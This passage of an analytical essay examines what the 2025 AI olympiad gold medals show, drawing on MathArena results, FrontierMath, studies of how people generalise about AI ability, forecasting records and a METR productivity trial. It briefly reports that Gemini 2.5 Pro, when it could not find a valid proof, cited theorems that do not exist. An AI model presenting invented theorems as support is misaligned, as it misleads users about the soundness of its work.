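Google's result had more official support. The coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students', and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. But Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, and did not validate the model or the process that produced them. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reports Dolinar's caution that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved.

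OpenAI arranged its own marking, with three former medallists grading each proof independently. The IMO had asked the companies whose results it certified to wait until 28 July to publish, but OpenAI announced its score on 19 July. According to GDN Online, OpenAI said a member of the IMO's board had allowed it to publish after the closing ceremony. Anyone could read the proofs, so none of this is a reason to think they were wrong. But it does mean that the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the conditions under which its model worked, and mostly on Google's account of the conditions for Gemini.

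*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* says that Google also gave its model more thinking time, on top of the extra training, solutions and hints, but argues that this was still orders of magnitude less olympiad preparation than human contestants get. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the help cheating. It is less relevant to what the medal predicts, because we can assume without testing that a person who has spent years on olympiad problems can also do ordinary tasks, but we can't assume this of a model.

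Some contestants still did better than both models, which earned full marks on the first five problems and nothing on the sixth. The Express Tribune reports that 67 of the 630 students won gold, five of them with perfect scores. Marcus reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that six contestants solved the sixth problem completely and another 55 earned partial credit.

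### Publicly available models on the same problems

The two gold-level models were experimental, so ordinary users could not infer from their scores what to expect. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested six models that were or soon became publicly available. MathArena is a benchmark that uses new competition problems as soon as they appear, so developers have little chance to include them in training data.

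Each model wrote 32 proofs for each problem, then judged them against one another in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. The researchers repeated this four times and averaged the marks. Two human judges independently graded every submission without knowing which model had written it, using a marking scheme designed to resemble the official one.

The table shows the results for the two best models. The difficulty ratings come from Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team, and higher numbers mean harder problems.

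| Problem | Subject | Difficulty rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Gold-level models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 13.3 | 16.0 | 35 |

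A bronze medal required 19 points, so neither model would have won one. The other four scored much lower, from 7.0 points for OpenAI's o3 to 2.9 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because OpenAI released it after the contest.

Premise 3, that tasks have the same order of difficulty for AI systems as for people, does not hold within this one exam. Problem 1 was by far the easiest for people, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored five times as high on problem 3 as on problem 1. Problem 3 has the highest difficulty rating of any problem the gold-level models solved. GPT-5 got almost full marks on problem 5 and about a third of the marks on problem 1.

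The same models had excelled at competitions that require only a final answer. GPT-5, which earned 38% of the olympiad points, averaged 91.3% across four of these competitions. On the AIME, an American qualifying contest, it scored 95.0%, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants. A forecaster who knew only the final-answer scores would probably have expected an olympiad medal, since a student with that AIME score would be a plausible olympiad contestant.

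The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of contest. xAI's Grok 4 averaged 90.4% on the answer-only contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5%, but on the olympiad Grok 4 scored 5.0 points and Gemini scored 13.3. Many of Grok 4's first attempts were extremely short, and often gave an answer with no explanation. When Gemini could not find a valid proof, it often cited theorems that don't exist.

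Selecting the best attempt probably raised the scores a lot. One judge looked through some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament. So GPT-5's 16 points depended on a procedure that a person asking it a single question would not have used. Its 24 final answers cost about $200 to produce.

Epoch AI thinks this kind of extra computation could explain much of the gap to a gold-level score. It cites a UCLA professor who claimed to have gotten a gold-level score from Gemini 2.5 Pro by adding supporting software, without further training. When Epoch AI wrote, nobody had independently verified the claim, and the professor had not registered the method in advance. If the claim is correct, the gold-level models may have differed from the public ones more in consistency than in ability.

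### How hard the solved problems were

Epoch AI concluded in August 2025 that the gold medals were weak evidence of new ability, mainly because that year's problems were unusual. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five of the six had difficulty ratings between 5 and 25, which had happened only once before since 2000, when Chen's ratings begin. The sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached in that time.

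No problem was rated from 27 to 49, so a system would have scored 35 whether it could solve every problem rated up to 26 or every problem rated up to 49. The contest therefore could not distinguish a negligible improvement from a very large one.

Earlier systems had solved harder problems than these five. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 had a difficulty rating of 40, and the United States olympiad problem that a version of Gemini had solved by May was rated 30. A specialised system could also score 35. Harmonic, another company, solved the same five problems in 2025 with a system that writes formal proofs, as AlphaProof does.

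Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people, so they can't settle the question alone. Epoch AI also read the solutions for signs of creativity and found few. Problem 3 is about functions on the positive integers that satisfy a divisibility condition for every pair of numbers. The obvious step is to substitute particular values, especially primes, and it works. It shows that the function's values must divide certain powers, then that in all but one case they are powers of 2, and finally that they are at most four times the input. The models followed essentially this route, as people do.

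On problem 1, the gold-level models had to work around a step that people find easy. The problem asks about sets of lines that cover a triangular array of points. A person can see that in any array above a certain size, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle with the same structure, so only the smallest case needs detailed work. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence. The models needed paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to their lack of spatial intuition.

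Problem 6 did demand creativity. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and every column. A natural guess is 4,048, but much smaller numbers are possible, and the minimum is hard to find, let alone prove. No language model found it. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model recognised that it had no correct answer. That would be a useful ability, but the claim came from the developer.

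Epoch AI is right that the solved problems gave little opportunity for new ideas, but its case is weaker when the gold-level models are compared with public language models. None of the six models in MathArena averaged more than 0.3 points on problem 2 or 2.3 on problem 1, while the gold-level models earned full marks on both. Neither solution was elegant, and Epoch AI describes problem 2 as a "total grind". Still, working through such a problem without making a mistake is an ability that models that fail halfway lack.

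### Reliable proofs in ordinary language

The best argument that 2025 brought a real change is that the models were reliable, and Epoch AI accepts much of it. Both models could submit only one solution per problem, and each wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

Writing perfect proofs for all five problems requires high reliability on each. A model with an independent 80% chance on each problem would get all five right only about 33% of the time. To have a 50% chance of getting all five right, it would need about an 87% chance on each. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported only one set of solutions, so either could have been lucky, but it would be a considerable coincidence if both were. But companies may not announce poor results, so the published ones could make this reliability look more common than it was.

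When the United States olympiad took place in March 2025, no language model did well at first. By the summer, the best public models could solve two of its six problems. In its 2024 announcement, DeepMind had presented formal language partly as a solution to the plausible but incorrect steps that natural-language systems can produce. Hubert and colleagues still described the International Mathematical Olympiad as out of reach for language models in a paper that appeared after the 2025 contest but seems to have been written before it.

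How a system checks its work also matters. Lean can check automatically and with certainty whether a proof is correct, so AlphaProof can try millions of steps and discard the failures. Proofs in ordinary language have no such check, so to submit only good ones, a model has to apply, at least approximately, the standards of a human marker. Epoch AI points out that this could be relevant to any field where results are hard to verify but people can recognize good ones.

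Following up on an email is at most distantly similar to solving an olympiad problem. The standards for a good email are less clear than those for a proof, and an olympiad problem contains everything needed to solve it. The 2025 results are good evidence that a language model can apply an exacting standard over several pages of argument, but they provide no evidence that it can notice several days later that an email hasn't been answered.

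"Unaided" also needs some qualification. According to the companies, nobody translated the problems or corrected the proofs. But Gemini had hints and worked solutions, and parallel exploration can do some of what MathArena's 32 attempts and tournament did, without outsiders seeing it. The reliability depends on the whole setup, including however much computation it used, so the same model might be less reliable with less computation.

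### A medal threshold set by people

Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI called medals a "fickle metric", and the scores from both years support this. DeepMind's specialised systems missed gold by one point in 2024, and both language models won gold in 2025 with the minimum score. A single mark for partial progress could have changed the medal in either year without any difference in what AI could do.

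A hypothetical system that solves every problem rated 30 or below and none rated higher would have scored 35 in 2025 and won gold. In a normal year, with two problems rated above 30, it would score 28 and usually win silver. Epoch AI reports that four complete solutions were enough for gold in only three of the ten years before the 2025 contest, and that gold required five in the other seven.

The gold threshold also depends on which problems the organisers choose. If they replaced an easy combinatorics problem with a difficult geometry problem of a type that AlphaGeometry 2 could already solve, the threshold would fall and a system like that would score higher. A language model might also solve a problem easily by using an obscure theorem that the organisers had assumed no contestant would know.

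A more informative report would give the marks for each problem, earlier AI systems' results on the same problems, and how many attempts and how much computation the new system used. Difficulty ratings also help, but they share some of the medal's weakness because they too reflect how hard problems are for people.

Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026) reports that about 670 students took the 2026 olympiad exams on 15 and 16 July. Gold required 29 points, six fewer than in 2025. An AI system could therefore qualify with four complete solutions and one point on a fifth, and a company could describe any score from 29 to 42 as gold. The lower threshold probably means students found the paper harder, but AI systems may not have.

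Official confirmation of such a result would leave open how the system produced it. In 2025, it covered the correctness of Google's answers, but information about the computing power, the preparation and the absence of human help rested on the company's own claims. When a developer marks its own system's answers, as OpenAI did in 2025, the marks also need separate confirmation. A result first obtained weeks after the contest is weaker evidence still, because solutions are online by then.

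### FrontierMath and research mathematics

Epoch AI said other tests would have to show whether AI could reason beyond medium-difficulty olympiad problems. Its FrontierMath benchmark soon provided some evidence. The hardest part of the benchmark, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the same month as the olympiad, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress.

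The two percentages are not exactly comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI released the corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to faulty problems, but errors on that scale could not explain a rise from 5% to almost 98%.

Balunovic and colleagues point out that FrontierMath mainly asks for a single final answer, which a model may reach by recognising a pattern or trying many possibilities. In MathArena's results, GPT-5 scored above 90% on answer-only contests but only 38% on olympiad proofs. A near-perfect Tier 4 score is therefore strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can find correct answers to very hard questions, but weaker evidence that it can prove them. Balunovic and colleagues also criticise private benchmarks generally,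 because outsiders can't reproduce the results and the creators may give some companies special access.

AI systems have since proved new results, including the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. How much confidence these proofs deserve depends on how they were checked. A proof that Lean accepts is almost certainly logically valid. Experts can also check a written proof, but this takes longer and they can miss errors. A result that a developer announces without either check is unverified.

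OpenAI's largest release came in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The model's success rate can't be calculated from the number of manuscripts without also knowing how many problems it attempted.

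A proof that passes Lean's check may not prove the intended theorem, because a person or program first has to translate the theorem into Lean and can make mistakes. Hubert and colleagues found faulty translations in two public benchmarks that they used to test AlphaProof. Some of the formal statements were false. Others had contradictory assumptions, and since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean would accept a proof of such a statement whether or not the original theorem was true. A mathematician relying on a formal proof can skip the argument, but still has to read the statement and its definitions carefully.

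None of these checks can assess creativity in choosing questions and inventing new branches of mathematics, which Toby Ord thought AI had yet to show. Hubert and colleagues, who built AlphaProof, likewise say that developing a sense of which ideas are interesting or beautiful is an open problem for AI.

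## How people generalise from seeing an AI succeed or fail

Most people who hear that an AI system has won an olympiad medal don't know which problems it solved or how. To guess what else it can do, they have to assume something about which abilities occur together, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks they make the same assumptions they make about people. Experiments since 2024 partly support him. People expect AI to struggle with what humans find hard (premise 3), but they generalise from one subject to another more cautiously than premise 2 implies.

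### What a single answer changes

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people revise their expectations of a language model after seeing one answer. They call the pattern the human generalisation function and write it as

b(*x* | *x*′, *f*)

This is the probability that a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly, after seeing how it answered a different question, *x*′.

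Participants recruited online first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, including academic subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. The survey, which did not name the models, produced 18,972 examples.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. To collect more revisions, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates, and then used more of those pairs. The full dataset therefore overstates how often people generalise.

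BERT's success shows that people generalise in a regular way. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the model had answered correctly did so 60% of the time.

BERT's predictions suggest that a wrong answer about chemistry makes people reconsider whether an AI understands metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't affect what they expect of its arithmetic. Wrong answers also have more influence than right ones. For random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance that people would revise their expectations was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour would change little, but a wrong answer would make people more likely to revise their expectations for a hard chemistry question. This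 resembles the reverse form of the inference, in which people treat failure at something easy as evidence against the ability to do something hard.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of premise 2, that people assume a single ability governs everything. Someone who believed that should revise their expectations at least slightly after almost every answer. But one answer to an exam question is weak evidence, and people might generalise more widely from an olympiad medal.

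### Why a stronger model can do worse

People's expectations of a model determine what they use it for. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models, one that can do all arithmetic and nothing else, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people usually learn earlier.

A user who recognises the weaker model's limits gives it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The user then sees the stronger model do calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it questions in all three subjects. If each subject has the same number of questions, the stronger model gets only two thirds right, even though it can do everything the weaker model can.

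Vafa and colleagues looked for this problem in practice by comparing eight models' answers with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. If people give a model a probability *b* of answering correctly, a right answer earns *b* and a wrong answer earns α(1 − *b*). The score is the total as a share of the highest possible total. A larger α puts more weight on questions the model gets wrong. Someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure of it treats one mistake as cancelling out 99 right answers, so α is 99. The table gives the scores for four of the models.

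| How sure the user must be | Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which is most harmful where mistakes have serious consequences.

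The numbers support this conclusion only weakly. At 99%, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so the score is close to one minus people's average confidence on the questions the model gets wrong. That confidence is roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. With only 500 sampled pairs of questions, a gap this small could well be noise. The score is also a share of each model's own maximum, so making fewer mistakes barely raises it. A cautious user might still suffer less harm from GPT-4 overall.

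Llama-2 answered a question about income and saving correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions but failed an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested premise 3 more directly. In their model, people judging someone's performance in a subject assume that the person has a single level of ability and that each task has a level of difficulty. Success is more likely when ability is higher or the task is easier. Successes on hard tasks and failures on easy ones are the most informative about ability.

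Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. The strong student is six times as likely to solve a hard problem, but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem, but only 2.25 times as likely to fail a hard one.

Applying this reasoning to an AI system requires knowing which tasks are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people fill this gap with human difficulty:

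perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

They call this human projection. If λ is 0, people correctly judge how difficult tasks are for AI, and if λ is 1, they fully accept premise 3.

The experiment used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. A problem's human difficulty was the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and did about equally well on those people found easy and those they found hard. Participants could earn small rewards for accurate predictions. One group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on some of the problems, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do.

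Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but it solved roughly 80% of both. Predictions for people fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, however, predictions for people fell almost as gently as they did for ChatGPT. This suggests that the difference in steepness arose because participants think machines are better at mathematics, and not necessarily because they projected only part of human difficulty onto ChatGPT.

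Participants then learned whether ChatGPT had solved one problem, and revised their prediction for another. Their expectations rose more after it solved a problem that people find hard. The estimated effect implies a rise about 13 percentage points larger for a problem that 87% of people get wrong than for one that 7% get wrong. After a failure, expectations fell more if the problem was easy for people, but the same gap in difficulty made a difference of only about 5 points.

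This is good evidence that people are more impressed by an AI's success when the task is hard for humans. It doesn't show that they would expect an AI that won a mathematics medal to be good at office work. Both problems were mathematical, and Dreyfuss and Raux always asked for revised predictions about hard problems, because participants already expected ChatGPT to do so well on easy ones that their predictions could barely rise.

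Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. Someone who knows little about an AI system needs some initial assumption, and learning about each task separately would take much longer. Projection does less harm in areas such as programming, where tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for models.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

A field experiment tested the related habit of judging an AI system by how human its mistakes look. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to an answer that people have already checked. When it makes a mistake, it typically gives good advice on a different question.

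Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. Some participants saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others saw stranger mistakes, such as a discussion of baby food brands in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally useless.

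Participants' estimates of how often Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly fell 80% more after the strange mistakes than after the more human ones. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of those who saw the strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second used Dewey within three weeks, so the effect on actual use is less certain.

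A strange mistake would be a bad sign in a human adviser, but Dewey's answers were mostly very useful despite such mistakes. The same caution applies to inferring from GPT-5's counting errors that it is bad at other tasks.

### What people learn from experience

People could abandon these assumptions once they have seen enough of an AI's work, but in theory someone who projects human difficulty onto AI completely never will. If the AI does better than people at the tasks that person has given it, they conclude that it has more ability than people and give it everything. If it does worse, they stop using it. Dreyfuss and Raux show that such a person never settles on using AI for only one kind of task, even when that would work best.

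They tested this by having participants make 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, with feedback after each. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. Half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI presented in a human-like way, and the rest with the same AI described as a black box. The table shows what participants chose for a final set of 20 problems.

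| Final choice | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI only for hard problems | 55% | 73% |

In an earlier sample of 309 people, presenting the AI as a black box also made participants less likely to choose AI for everything, but no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled the problems by school level in the later sample. The evidence that a less human-like presentation improves decisions is therefore tentative.

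Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants chose the mixed policy that complete projection rules out. Many people can evidently learn where an AI is strong and weak, at least with immediate feedback and tasks sorted into two labelled groups. Using AI for everything would also be only slightly worse than the best policy, solving about 13.2 of the 20 final problems instead of 14.4.

Seeing how well an AI does one task can mislead people about how well it will do the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use a simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. They fixed its accuracy at 30%, 60% and 90%, respectively, and varied the order of the tasks. For every 10 points higher participants rated the AI at the end of one task, their expectations at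 the start of the next were 3 to 4 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues consider any such carry-over between unrelated tasks irrational. This is too strict as a general rule, because benchmark scores correlate across models, so success at one task can be some evidence about another. But the carry-over was misleading in this experiment, because the AI was always less accurate on the task that came after the one where it was 90% accurate.

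Within each task, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as Bayes's rule prescribes. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of ratings did not change at all after feedback, while the rest changed by about 95% of the prescribed amount. Biswas and colleagues caution that the 95% figure doesn't mean people are nearly ideal reasoners, because it leaves out every case in which they didn't react. Some people who left a rating unchanged may also have revised their belief slightly without bothering to report it, and the same could be true of the many unchanged estimates in the survey by Vafa and colleagues.

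Using AI may correct some beliefs much more than others. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without access to AI predicted that it would raise their own test scores by 25.5 percentage points, when the actual effect was 3.9. Students given access predicted 3.0 points for themselves but 11.2 for other people, not much below the 14.2 predicted for others by students without access. These predictions were about how much AI helps people, not how accurate it is. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) also concerns how much AI helps, and reports that people overestimate the benefits of using it for simple tasks, such as naming the colour that white and black paint make together.

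The 2024 findings may be out of date because the models and their users have changed. Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalise differently as they came to understand language models better, and recommended repeating the measurements over time. The 2026 experiments measured other beliefs, so they can't show whether the way people generalise has changed.

### From users to forecasters

These experiments mostly asked members of the public to judge what an existing system could do. A forecaster may know much more about how developers train models and how scores have changed, and so may rely less on how hard a task is for people. But even a forecaster who judges current systems correctly can still use human difficulty to predict future ones, a mistake none of these experiments would detect. For example, they might know that a medal-winning model can't follow up on an email, yet expect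 developers to fix this soon because people find following up easy.

Experts may make this mistake too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a language model's answers resemble human judgements, researchers who use models in place of human participants may expect its performance to extend to related tasks as a person's would. The paper raises this as a possibility and does not measure how often it happens.

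A randomised experiment with experienced forecasters would provide better evidence. They could estimate when AI will do ordinary office tasks, read about an AI feat, and then revise their estimates. All would get the same technical details, but only some would learn how few people can perform the feat. If that information alone made forecasters expect the office tasks sooner, they would be judging how hard tasks are for AI by how hard they are for people. To test the reverse inference, researchers could describe an AI failing at a simple task and ask for new estimates of when AI will achieve difficult feats.

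Forecasts made before a scheduled contest would show how much weight forecasters give to a real feat. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that AI will be able to manage an office inbox within two years if a system gets a perfect score at the next olympiad, and a 30% chance if none does. The odds are about 0.67 with a perfect score and 0.43 without one, a ratio of about 1.6. With enough such forecasts, researchers could check whether ordinary competence follows feats as often as forecasters expect. A forecast that gives only a date is much less informative, because someone who assumes that AI finds the same tasks hard as people do could choose the same year as someone who extrapolates a measured trend.

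## How forecasts based on AI feats have fared

Several people estimated the probability of AI winning an olympiad gold before it happened, and most of those estimates look too low in hindsight. Assuming that AI must master ordinary tasks first would produce this error, but other mistakes could also produce it. The record is more mixed for the opposite error, expecting too much practical competence after a run of impressive results.

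### Forecasts of an olympiad gold

The largest set of forecasts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters, who had done well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts made predictions, argued about them in teams and revised them until the end of October. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

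| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought the olympiad gold much less likely than the other three results, which superforecasters gave an average probability of 12% and experts 30%. A forecaster who believed that gold required broad, human-like intelligence might well have rated it least likely. But both groups also underestimated progress in reading comprehension and exam knowledge, so they probably underestimated how quickly language models would improve at everything. If so, the four misses share a cause and are weaker evidence than four independent misses.

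The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

In November 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, discussed whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his probability of a gold between 2022 and 2025 below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. The formal challenge they were discussing required an open-source system, but Yudkowsky left that condition out of his forecast because a company might be able to win without publishing its model.

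Christiano was more confident that AI would not solve the hardest problem, giving it less than a 4% chance of doing so. Someone asked whether a system that could solve the hardest problem would probably be able to solve the others too. Christiano replied that among people, solving such problems correlates with winning gold, but "unfortunately for machines it looks quite noisy". He thought many geometry problems and three-variable inequalities were "easy for machines and hard for humans", as were some equations in whole numbers and some problems about functions. He expected machines to struggle most with the hardest problems, especially ad hoc ones that no standard method fits.

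He was right about this at the 2024 olympiad, where AlphaProof solved problem 6 but failed problem 5, which was much easier for the contestants. Christiano had also fixed a rule for choosing the hardest problem. It was problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Otherwise it was problem 6. The rule picked problem 3 in 2024, which AlphaProof failed, and problem 6 in 2025, which both gold-level models failed. His forecast therefore seems to have held up, although someone who had given AI a 20% chance of solving the hardest problem would also have been on the right side.

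His forecast for gold was less successful, even though he had allowed for an unusually convenient paper. One commenter, a former silver medallist who had served on another olympiad's jury, gave the 2015 paper as an example. Its five easiest problems were two in geometry, an easy one in combinatorics and two of other types that suit machines. A dedicated system might have scored 35 on that paper while being nowhere near able to solve the remaining problem, which was also in combinatorics. The gold-level models got much the same result in 2025, but they used general methods rather than a solver for each type of problem.

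Christiano proposed scoring the disagreement in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The gold earned Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit. Without it, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. By the same rule, the tournament's experts beat its superforecasters by 1.9 bits. These are small amounts of evidence about whose judgement to trust, since an event with a probability of 8% happens about one time in twelve. A commenter objected that each man had thought about the question for only a few hours, and Christiano largely agreed that readers needn't change their opinion of either man much.

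Other forecasters came closer. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. For the informatics olympiad, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median date of November 2025. The site's 2022 question, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal*, resolved in February 2025, slightly before the range containing the middle half of their probability. But they could keep revising their forecasts as AI improved, so this is a less demanding test than a forecast fixed in 2022.

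### What forecasters thought gold would imply

Christiano wrote in 2022 that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. His odds would move from 1:3 to about 2:3, so he thought gold was about twice as likely if transformative AI was on course to arrive by 2040 as if it wasn't. If he had treated gold as near-proof that it was, with a likelihood ratio of 100, his probability would have risen to 97%.

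He also said in advance that he would change his estimate less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That happened, so by his own standard the 2025 result justified an estimate below 40%. Nobody can judge this update by late 2026. Even in 2040, a single outcome will provide little evidence about whether 25% or 40% was the better estimate.

A year later, an online bettor, azsantosk (2023), drew a much stronger conclusion in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. The bettor expected that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything else "fundamental". The bettor wanted doubters to state their views beforehand, so that a gold would surprise them into changing their minds. If AI didn't come close, the bettor would conclude that superintelligence was further away, even if language models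 were replacing many human jobs by then.

The 2025 gold medal won the bet but did not support the claim about what would follow. Three months later, the best AI still fell short of professionals on nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 also lacked long-term memory, which seems fundamental in any ordinary sense. A defender could reply, as a commenter pointed out in 2023, that winning an olympiad medal isn't the same as beating humans at mathematics. Whether AI has done that even now depends on how much weight one gives to choosing good questions and inventing new fields, so the claim is too vague to settle as stated.

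Some commenters under the same post expected the opposite. One predicted that developers would build systems that were extremely good at mathematics but "generally incompetent at most real world tasks", and compared them to the program that mastered Go. Another said that skills that seem to require general intelligence in people had often turned out to be separable from it.

These predictions proved right about what was possible. The commenters' comparison with Go was a good description of AlphaProof and Harmonic's formal-proof system, which did very well on olympiad problems but could not do office work. But it would have led them to misjudge Gemini and OpenAI's model, which reached gold using technology that also writes emails and programs.

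A third view fell between these. It was apparently Christiano's, since a reply to it cites his earlier 40% figure as the writer's own. He estimated that olympiad problems took people 100 to 1,000 times as long as the questions machines could then solve, and that the hardest research problems took 100 to 1,000 times as long as olympiad problems. He placed transformative research and development probably somewhere between those two. He would be surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, or equally large improvements in algorithms, were not enough to get there from olympiad gold. But he also thought developers would need to build data and feedback for particular research tasks, so he wasn't assuming that olympiad skill would carry over to research by itself.

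Another commenter put this on a single scale of difficulty, with school mathematics at 1, olympiad problems at 100, practical research and development at 1,000 and typical mathematical research at 10,000. The commenter placed GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10, which implied that GPT-5 would reach olympiad level, and found this uncomfortable. The forecast got the date about right. GPT-5 fell short of bronze in MathArena's test, but an experimental OpenAI model won gold a few weeks before GPT-5 came out. This success isn't evidence about whether practical research is the next step on the same scale for a machine.

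### Forecasts of how much AI would help programmers

The best-measured case of overprediction comes from a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before learning whether they could use AI on a task, the programmers forecast how long it would take them with and without AI. Outside experts also predicted AI's overall effect after reading a detailed description of the study.

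| Source of estimate | Change in time with AI allowed | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, beforehand | −39% | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | −38% | 62 minutes |
| The programmers, beforehand | −24% | 76 minutes |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

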